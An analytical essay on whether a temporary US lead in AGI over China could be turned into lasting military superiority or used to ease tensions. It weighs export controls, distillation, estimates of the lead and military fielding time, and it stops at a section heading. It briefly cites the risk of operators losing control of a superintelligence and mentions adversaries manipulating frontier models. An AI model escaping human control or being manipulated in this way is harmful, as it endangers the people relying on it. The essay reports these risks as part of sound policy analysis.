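# The argument that a temporary lead in AGI would let democracies consolidate military advantage or wait out geopolitical tensions

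## The argument and its premises

Several AI executives and security writers argue that the United States and its allies should slow China's progress in artificial intelligence so that democracies reach the most powerful systems first, if only by a year or two. They think a government could use even a temporary lead to build a military superiority that outlasts it, or to make the technology safer and bargain with Beijing while tensions cool.

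The idea has spread well beyond the AI companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which opposes such a race, collects examples. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, endorsed actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", and Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Statements like these leave out most of the reasoning. It takes several steps to get from "it is better to be ahead" to "a lead of eighteen months will make us safe", and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

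### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a stricter definition in *Against racing to AGI*, requiring it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, finds the term imprecise and writes instead of "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He means roughly the same thing, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

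A *lead* is the time, in months, between one side reaching a given AI capability and its rival reaching it. *Compute* is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, used to train and run AI models. American and allied firms make the best chips, so Washington can try to withhold compute from a rival through export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014, is superiority great enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers.

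These thresholds are easy to conflate. The boldest military claims are about superintelligence, while many forecasts of early arrival are about AGI, so a reader can accept that AGI is a few years off without accepting any claim about world domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing, concentrates on superintelligence because the case for a decisive military advantage is clearest there. With AGI, a state might gain more by spreading the technology through its economy than by developing it first.

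### Four statements of the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the starkest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects AI that can do AI research to bring superintelligence soon after AGI, and he thinks whoever has superintelligence will dominate those without it. He thinks China could still win by building more power plants and data centres than the United States and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. China's rulers could then hold power permanently, he argues, because robot police would obey them and never join a rebellion.

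So far the argument is for winning, but when Aschenbrenner discusses the length of the lead, he focuses on safety and diplomacy. He argues that with a two-month lead, the United States would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development with no margin for error. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of that time, for instance by pausing for six months to make sure its systems were under control. Once an American victory was clear, Washington would offer Beijing noninterference in China's affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety norms and a nonproliferation regime. He calls hopes for an earlier treaty fanciful because, if a few months' lead is decisive, each side has too much to gain from racing ahead in secret. He also acknowledges the danger of war, writing that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous", at least at the start.

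Amodei's essay of October 2024 is mostly about medicine and economic growth, and it spends only a few paragraphs on the strategy, which he offers as his "current guess". He calls it the "entente strategy", after a RAND Corporation paper that had not yet been published. A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve robust military superiority (the stick) and offer a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) to every country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares the carrot with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become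 isolated, until they too did better by accepting the offer than by fighting a superior foe. The hoped-for result is an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that opposes the whole approach, names both men among those who take a strategy of decisive strategic advantage seriously. That description fits Aschenbrenner better than Amodei, who wants superiority over autocracies and a growing coalition but does not write about disarming anyone. But Amodei's terms for Beijing are harsher in one respect. Aschenbrenner would leave the Communist Party alone at home, while Amodei wants to promote democracy everywhere. Later in the essay, Amodei imagines AI that dictators cannot block, giving every dissident the skills of the organiser who helped to topple Slobodan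 Milošević in Serbia. A Chinese leader could perhaps tolerate Aschenbrenner's bargain, but he would have good reason to read Amodei's as a plan for his removal and so would be less likely to accept it quietly.

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap models that came close to American ones. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* he argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got the chips, the world would be bipolar, but he did not expect the balance to hold, because China could put more of its talent and capital into military uses and has a large industrial base. If China did not get them, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time. He added that because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into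 a durable advantage".

Amodei presented a durable advantage only as a possibility. It would depend on AI helping to improve AI, an effect he had played down three months earlier. A footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that AI will probably help to improve AI, but less than people imagine, because things other than intelligence become the bottleneck. The two passages are consistent, since a modest effect might still keep a leader ahead.

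The fullest policy statement is Anthropic's paper *2028* (May 2026), which sets out two scenarios. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and curbs distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and China gets the equivalent of a 2028 model only in 2029 or 2030. Democracies gain "breathing room" to set the rules for AI, their advantage deters aggression, and the United States has leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second scenario, Washington does nothing, Chinese labs stay a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Anthropic also fears that such a close race would lead labs in both countries to skimp on safety.

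Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. The paper therefore describes a lead that keeps growing, not a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's criticism applies only partly to it, because they define the racing view by the belief in such an advantage. They reason that without one there is no goal to race to and the loser may catch up in time. The paper's choice of just two scenarios is harder to defend, since neither includes a Chinese attempt to break the lead by force or a limit on AI that the two governments negotiate while they are roughly level.

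Three of these four texts come from Anthropic or its chief executive, and Anthropic sells the technology whose rapid development they recommend. In *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei, the physicist Max Tegmark asks whether "scaling quickly" is self-serving advice from an industry that would like to avoid regulation. He leaves the question open but alludes to the tobacco and oil industries. The measures in Anthropic's paper would help the company as well as the country: fewer chips for its Chinese competitors, penalties for labs that copy its models, and government promotion of American AI abroad. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, also cite a pitch reported by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic tried to attract investors by predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for other companies to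 catch.

None of this makes the argument wrong. Aschenbrenner, who did not work for Anthropic, reached similar conclusions four months before Amodei's essay. But Anthropic's estimates of how far China trails, and of how much export controls contribute to that gap, need checking against sources with no commercial stake in the answer.

### The seven premises

Put together, the case comes to seven claims:

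1. Very powerful AI matters greatly for military power.
2. Delaying a rival can produce a useful lead.
3. The holder can turn the lead into force before it expires.
4. The holder can make the advantage last, or can use the time to ease tensions.
5. The rival will not answer with a ruinous race or a war.
6. The holder stays democratic and in control of its AI.
7. This course beats seeking an agreement now.

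Critics have drawn up shorter lists of premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the call to race: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and someone else is racing or soon will be. These assumptions give reasons to hurry but leave open what a country does with a temporary lead, which premises 3 and 4 address. Amadori and colleagues come closer to addressing this with what they call the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect automated AI research to make a lead self-reinforcing, the leader to turn that lead into overwhelming military power, and that power to neutralise opponents by force, threat or diplomacy. The doctrine presupposes that the operators can control a superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues point out that if they can't, the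 same rapid progress would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Some of the premises come in stronger and weaker forms. Almost nobody denies that AI will matter to armed forces in the way that radar or computers did. The claim that AI will give its first owner a decisive advantage is much stronger. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, the technology would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Premise 3, that the lead can be turned into force in time, is more plausible for some kinds of force than others. Anthropic maintains that a government can field a new capability in autonomous targeting or the discovery of software vulnerabilities within "weeks, not years". That is plausible for software, but less so for anything that a factory has to build, since Amodei himself lists hardware among the things that intelligence cannot hurry.

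Premise 7, the comparison with an agreement, has a simple piece of game theory behind it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the advocates' picture as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in arbitrary units of which only the order matters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | you 3, rival 3 | you 0, rival 4 |
| **You race** | you 4, rival 0 | you 2, rival 2 |

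If the rival holds back, racing earns you 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing earns you 2 instead of 0. So each side races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Someone who accepts this reasoning will like the idea of an agreement but distrust any actual agreement. Export controls then look attractive because they reduce the rival's ability to race without relying on its promises.

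The conclusion depends on how a state ranks the possible outcomes. Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either reaches AGI, because nobody yet knows how to control what they are building. If such a disaster is more likely when both sides race than when only one does, a state whose rival is racing may do better to come second than to race too. The conclusion also depends on the rival's intentions. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could create the competitor that Washington fears.

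If the seven premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all seven would hold about one time in five. That figure is unfair to the advocates, who can reply that they are choosing among bad options. Amadori and colleagues observe that those who want to win and then negotiate do not confidently predict that the democracies will prevail; they present staying ahead as the way to improve the odds. The figure also does not reflect how much the consequences depend on which premise fails. If export controls produce no useful lead, or the lead expires before the weapons arrive, the United States has wasted money and goodwill. If China answers with war, or the leading country loses control of its own AI, everyone may be worse off than if nobody had led.

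### Consolidating and waiting

Premise 4 covers two different plans. A government could *consolidate*, using the lead to build military superiority that will last after the rival catches up in AI. Or it could *wait*, accepting that the lead will end and using the time for safety research, rule-making and talks, perhaps also hoping that the political mood in Beijing improves or its leaders change.

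Consolidating military advantage requires the strong form of premise 1, an AI that transforms military power, along with factories and armed forces that can absorb it before the lead ends. It requires very little goodwill, since a rival that cannot resist does not have to be reconciled. But it relies more heavily on premises 5 and 6. A state that expects permanent subordination has a very strong reason to act first, and Aschenbrenner himself worries about "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western effort. If the plan works, no foreign power could restrain the winner, so the outcome would depend on the winner's own institutions and its control of its AI.

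Waiting out tensions requires a weaker military premise than consolidating an advantage. AI must matter enough that the leader is safer ahead than level with its rival, but the leader doesn't need to field a new arsenal in eighteen months. The lead may have to be longer, though, because diplomacy between great powers is slow. Waiting also requires, as consolidating does not, that geopolitical conditions improve during the lead and stay improved after it ends. Otherwise the rival reaches the same capability a year or two late and resents having been held back.

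The four texts mix the two plans. Anthropic describes both breathing room, which belongs to the plan to wait, and an ever-growing lead, which belongs to the plan to consolidate. In Amodei's entente, adversaries accept the incentives because they would otherwise face coercion. Aschenbrenner would offer his deal only once Beijing knew that it could not win. Both men's bargains therefore depend on the prospect of consolidation, and they cannot fall back on waiting if that prospect turns out to be unrealistic. A government in Beijing that expected to catch up in eighteen months could prolong the talks until it had.

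## How a lead is gained by delaying a rival, and how long it lasts

Export controls leave Chinese chipmakers short of advanced chipmaking machines and fast memory, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that writes about AI risk. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, and American rules have barred its sale there since December 2024. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and 80,000 Hours credits much of that gap to the controls.

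A lab that is short of chips has to train smaller models. It also runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to get more out of the chips it has. And it can serve fewer customers, which leaves it less money to reinvest. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, though that is partly because most give their best models away.

A gap in chips becomes a gap in time because the follower can still match a given model later, once it has more chips and better methods have reduced the computation required. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate of this delay by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that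 advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months. Long leads are therefore hard to achieve, since Washington would have to double the ratio again, to 32, to extend the lead from 13 months to 16.

Anthropic expects the gap to compound. More compute lets a lab find more improvements, and as AI models take over AI research, the lab with more chips will also have more automated researchers. This holds if discoveries stay with the lab that makes them and the follower cannot use the leader's models for its own research. Neither condition is assured, and Anthropic itself complains that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their work.

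### Where the lead leaks away

Much of the computing power that keeps China close comes from American chips, and 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used by gamers and designers, because the cards fall just under the export limits. Other chips are smuggled. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and another group relabelled top Nvidia chips with an invented brand. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

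But a company that cannot import a server can rent time on one abroad, and 80,000 Hours considers renting the biggest way around the export controls. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, in October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly say whether this covered the sale of computing time. Data centres opened in Southeast Asia to sell it. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take the model home.

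The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted the renting of computing power with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed if their operator starts selling computing time to such customers. The agency will decide applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so some large-scale renting may continue. A Chinese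 company could perhaps also rent small amounts at unconnected sites, because the threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. That would help it more with serving customers than with training a frontier model.

Early signs suggest that losing access to rented chips is hurting Chinese AI labs. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed reports of idle capacity in Asian data centres and delayed releases at the Chinese lab Zhipu, which allegedly had fewer advanced chips. These second-hand reports date from the week after the rule took effect and cannot show how much slower Chinese progress will be in a year.

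Distillation may shorten the American lead more than any other leak. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that many developers use the technique legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over rivals who collect a model's answers without permission to train their own. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (Wildeford and Bearman) recounts Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September 2026, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

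Distillation lets a lab skip much of the cost of trial and error by training on the answers of a rival's model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. The Institute for Progress estimates that China's shortage of compute should set it back 13 months, but that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months, as much as having four times as many chips would. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

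How much Chinese progress depends on distillation is disputed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) accepts that distilled data gives a lab a good start on reasoning but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the operations that Anthropic described "very mixed". Experiments show that distillation works, but not how much China owes to it. In one, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own strongest model, not a rival's. The Institute for Progress used DeepSeek's distillation experiments to calibrate its estimate, and ChinaTalk, which relies on that estimate, calls evidence of this kind scarce.

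Better evidence of how much distillation helps Chinese labs may come soon. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look harder for suspicious accounts, and Anthropic says that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data as a result. If distillation saves Chinese labs half a year and these defences hold, the labs should fall visibly further behind during 2027. But the defences may not hold, because a grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to stop rivals copying a model's programming skill, because customers have to see the code.

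The theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, could wipe out a lead of any length. The thief would get a finished system without training it, though he would still need chips to run it. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay.

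Ideas also spread, and chip controls don't stop them. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that labs can reconstruct a method from public information once they know it works. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Followers also save money. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American labs pay a premium for new training data and practice environments, which the sellers offer more widely and far more cheaply a few months later.

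### How large the lead is

Almost every published estimate of the US lead over China measures how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, contrasts this backward-looking gap with the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach the current US level. A strategist who plans to use a lead needs the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast and matches the backward-looking one only if both sides keep to the same pace.

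| Source | Months | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Models since 2023, scored on an index of general capability |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 | How long ago American models scored as well as China's best do now, across dozens of tests |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7, plus about 2 | Released models, plus an allowance for those that American labs keep to themselves |
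| Hindustan Times | 3 to 6 | Researchers' estimates as of October 2026 |
| Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6, perhaps growing to 9 | Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models, then a projection |
| Anthropic | "at least several" | The company's summary of existing estimates, May 2026 |
| Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym | rarely more than 6 to 12 | A remark in passing, November 2026 |

Estimates of the American lead differ less than the rhetoric about it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that China is "nanoseconds" behind, a claim that would serve Nvidia's interest in selling chips there. Amodei's range is an upper limit, which he gives only to show that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. The blogger thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if it is measured by China's ability to advance the frontier by itself.

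Mozilla's estimate is for the lag of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. This can differ from China's lag, though people often equate the two because Chinese labs release many of the best open-weight models. American organisations such as the Allen Institute for AI publish them too, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best work private. The open-weight lag overstates China's lag if China's strongest model is private, and understates it if the strongest open-weight model comes from another country.

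Release dates also distort the picture. American labs often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, which is why ChinaTalk adds its two months. And since each lab releases a major model only every few weeks or months, a single release can cut a country's measured lag from six months to two overnight, with no sudden change in what its labs know. Test scores don't help much either, because a difference in points does not show how long it will take to close. Tom's Hardware reports that in late November the best public American model scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model scored 47, but the firm had recently changed its method.

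The Institute for Progress's conversion gives a rough check on the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Without distillation, the present compute ratio of 16 gives a lead of 13 months. If China also lost the American chips that 80,000 Hours expects to supply two thirds of its compute, the ratio would triple and the lead would grow to about 18 months. A 24-month lead would take a ratio of roughly 170. The lower half of Anthropic's range therefore looks attainable if China loses almost all access to distillation and American chips, but the top would require something more, such as compounding gains from automated research. Even 18 months is generous, because the chips already in China will stay there. Anthropic also cites a study in which tighter controls leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. Under the same conversion, that ratio gives a lead of only 11 months, although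 the study compares whole countries rather than just the top labs.

The conversion could be wrong. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall as much as 60-fold in a year. At that rate, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about eight months. A commenter objects that the result rests mainly on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, that later labs could easily improve on because their makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

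Any of these estimates could also change if the leader slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capability that China owes to its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. Distillation and copied methods help a follower stay close to the leader but cannot put it ahead. If American labs paused, Chinese labs would soon have less to copy. ChinaTalk's author concludes that a slowdown would use up much of the American lead but probably not all of it.

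### What a month is worth

How much a lead of a given number of months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. One common measure is the length of task an AI system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do it. If that length doubles every D months, a lead of L months lets the leader's systems handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the rival's can.

Suppose that D is 4 and that the rival's best system manages tasks of one hour. A leader who is four months ahead has a system that manages two hours. At 12 months ahead it manages eight hours, a full working day, and at 24 months 64 hours, or eight working days. The answer depends heavily on D:

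| Doubling time | 4-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |

If the doubling time is six months rather than three, a two-year lead shrinks from 256-fold to 16-fold. The length of the lead is also uncertain by several months, so no particular multiple deserves much weight. The table still shows why advocates who expect AI progress to speed up care so much about a few months, since each month of lead is worth more when the doubling time is shorter.

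Task length is also a poor guide to a system's military value. A system that can work alone for eight working days is not 64 times as useful to an army as one that can work alone for an hour. Its value depends more on whether it can do something decisive that the rival's system cannot, such as finding a flaw in a well-defended network, and whether the armed forces can put it to use before the rival catches up.

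No one has settled how many months of lead would be enough. Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that several people told her on a visit to Washington that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how big it needed to be. Without a target, the leader can keep tightening controls for years and never feel free to use its time for safety or talks.

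### Slowing China or making it self-sufficient

Opponents of the controls say China is learning to do without American technology because of them. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He sees the same thing happening with chips and says, without giving a source, that the Chinese firm Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

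Anthropic instead cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Both sets of figures can be right. Huawei's shipments can nearly double while its output falls relative to Nvidia's, if Nvidia grows faster and its chips improve more. The size of the lead depends more on this ratio than on the number of chips. Huawei may also struggle to sustain its growth in shipments, since only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

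The controls may not have caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, since Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before Washington restricted AI chips. Beijing's response when Washington eased the rules also shows that it wants independence whatever the US does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing had told its companies to hold off in order to protect its own chip industry.

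The critics still have a point about the longer run. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is trying to move from Nvidia's chips and software to Huawei's, and customers who have rewritten their programs for one system are slow to switch back. Each such move gives Huawei extra revenue and engineers extra experience. But China will need years to build machines like ASML's or to make enough fast memory, and the argument for a temporary lead is about the next two or three years. Over that period the controls probably slow China more than they help it. Anyone hoping for a permanent advantage in compute has more reason to worry about what Chinese chipmakers will be able to do in the 2030s.

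### The controls at the end of 2026

The US government was tightening its chip export rules as the year ended. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. A scandal over Megaspeed's links to Nvidia's chief executive had strengthened support in Congress for tougher laws.

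By early December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, and would restrict remote access to advanced chips overseas. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, first by negotiating and then by applying American rules to their companies. Lawmakers have softened its ban on servicing machines already in China to a licence requirement. None of the three was yet law. The House had passed a separate bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate had not acted on it by May.

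Accounts differ on how long the Overwatch ban would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised bill as a permanent ban. The difference matters to the argument for a lead because an 18-month ban that began at the end of 2026 would expire in mid-2028, and Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028.

China can also slow the United States down. It supplies rare earths for American missiles and drones, and many of the components in American data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Washington "has to tread carefully" for this reason. If Beijing withheld those components, American labs would get their new data centres later and lose part of the lead they had gained from the controls.

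## How an AI lead could become military superiority

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in military technology over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. By his account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug in and about as numerous as the coalition's forces, yet the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. He gives the losses as 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones.

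His figure of twenty years for a two-year lead assumes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then be worth at least ten years of ordinary progress. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be worth 10 to 20 years, and a lead of seven months, roughly what the United States has in today's models, would be worth about six years.

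But the coalition's advantage lay in stealth aircraft, guided bombs and night sights that it had already bought in large numbers, and in crews who had trained with them. A country whose labs are a year ahead has a better model but, at first, the same tanks and ships. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to supply the new weapons, multiplying quickly and producing millions of interceptors and billions of drones. His comparison therefore holds only if AI speeds up production and training as well as research. Another difference is that China has nuclear weapons and Iraq did not.

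### Fielding time

*Fielding time* is the time a state needs to turn an AI capability into weapons and forces that use it. It covers testing, certification, manufacturing, training and new doctrine. Suppose the leader's labs reach some capability L months before the rival's. The leader's forces have it once the leader's fielding time has passed, and the rival's forces have it after L months plus the rival's own fielding time. In between, only the leader has the capability in the field:

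Window = L + (rival's fielding time) − (leader's fielding time)

The fielding times below are invented to show how the sum behaves. All figures are in months.

| Example | Lead | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new weapon | 12 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| The same weapon, faster rival | 12 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Software, both sides fast | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Software, leader slow to certify it | 7 | 12 | 3 | −2 |

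A lead survives slow fielding if both armies are equally slow. If both take two years, the leader keeps its full 12 months, but the window opens two years late and the rival has longer to steal the design or prepare a defence. The window shrinks when the leader's army is slower than the rival's, and it closes once the difference in fielding time equals the lead. In the last row, the rival's soldiers get the software two months before the leader's, even though the rival's labs are seven months behind.

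That case is plausible. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that accrediting an AI model for American national-security use can take more than 12 months. He also relays reports that the planners of recent American operations against Iran used a 20-month-old version of Claude, partly because certification could not keep up. If the reports are right, the delay was nearly three times as long as the American lead over China. Graylin, a technology executive who has spent much of his career building American businesses in China, thinks Chinese agencies face far shorter delays because their government reviews models before public release. His reason is weak, because a review for public release does not establish that a model works in a weapon.

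The fullest account here of Chinese adoption comes from Anthropic, an interested party, so better evidence would help. The company reports that the People's Liberation Army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. It also claims, as a warning about Beijing, that a government can field new capabilities within weeks. If China can do so, the United States keeps its full lead in deployed capabilities only if American forces adopt them just as quickly.

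### Cyber operations, intelligence and planning

An AI lead would bring a military advantage soonest in cyber operations, which need little besides software, computing power and access to the target. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic says the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese analyst described his country as outmatched, comparing it to a swordsman facing a Gatling gun.

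The Firefox result is defensive, but a state that has such a model first can also break into its rival's systems while it repairs its own. This may be the best military use of a lead of only a few months. The advantage fades once the rival has a comparable model or has patched the holes. Graylin thinks this happens quickly, citing reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos and tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it at cyber tasks. Both models are American, so the tests do not show that China had caught up, but GPT-5.5 is on public sale, and any hacker, Chinese or otherwise, can try to use it.

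Hacking has a poor record as a way to defeat or coerce a strong state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that attempts to coerce nuclear-armed opponents with cyberattacks have had "extremely mixed" results, "to put it very generously". Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking to shut down whole armed forces. No past cyberattack has come close to that, but human hackers carried out those attacks, and a model that finds flaws far faster might do better.

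Intelligence analysis is also mostly software. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. An AI that could analyze all of it would improve American knowledge of Chinese forces without new satellites, and China might not notice. If it didn't, the advantage would last longer, because a rival does not start hiding things better until it knows they can be seen.

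Planners would still need to trust the system's output. In the same interview, Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that a defender could use AI to improve its deception and so cancel the gain in awareness. Rendall and colleagues add that adversaries have repeatedly manipulated frontier models, and that commanders who overlook this may rely too heavily on the models in a crisis. Certification is slow partly because it involves checking for such weaknesses. A leading state could skip these checks to field the model sooner, but it would risk acting on an enemy's decoys.

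### Autonomous weapons and faster weapons research

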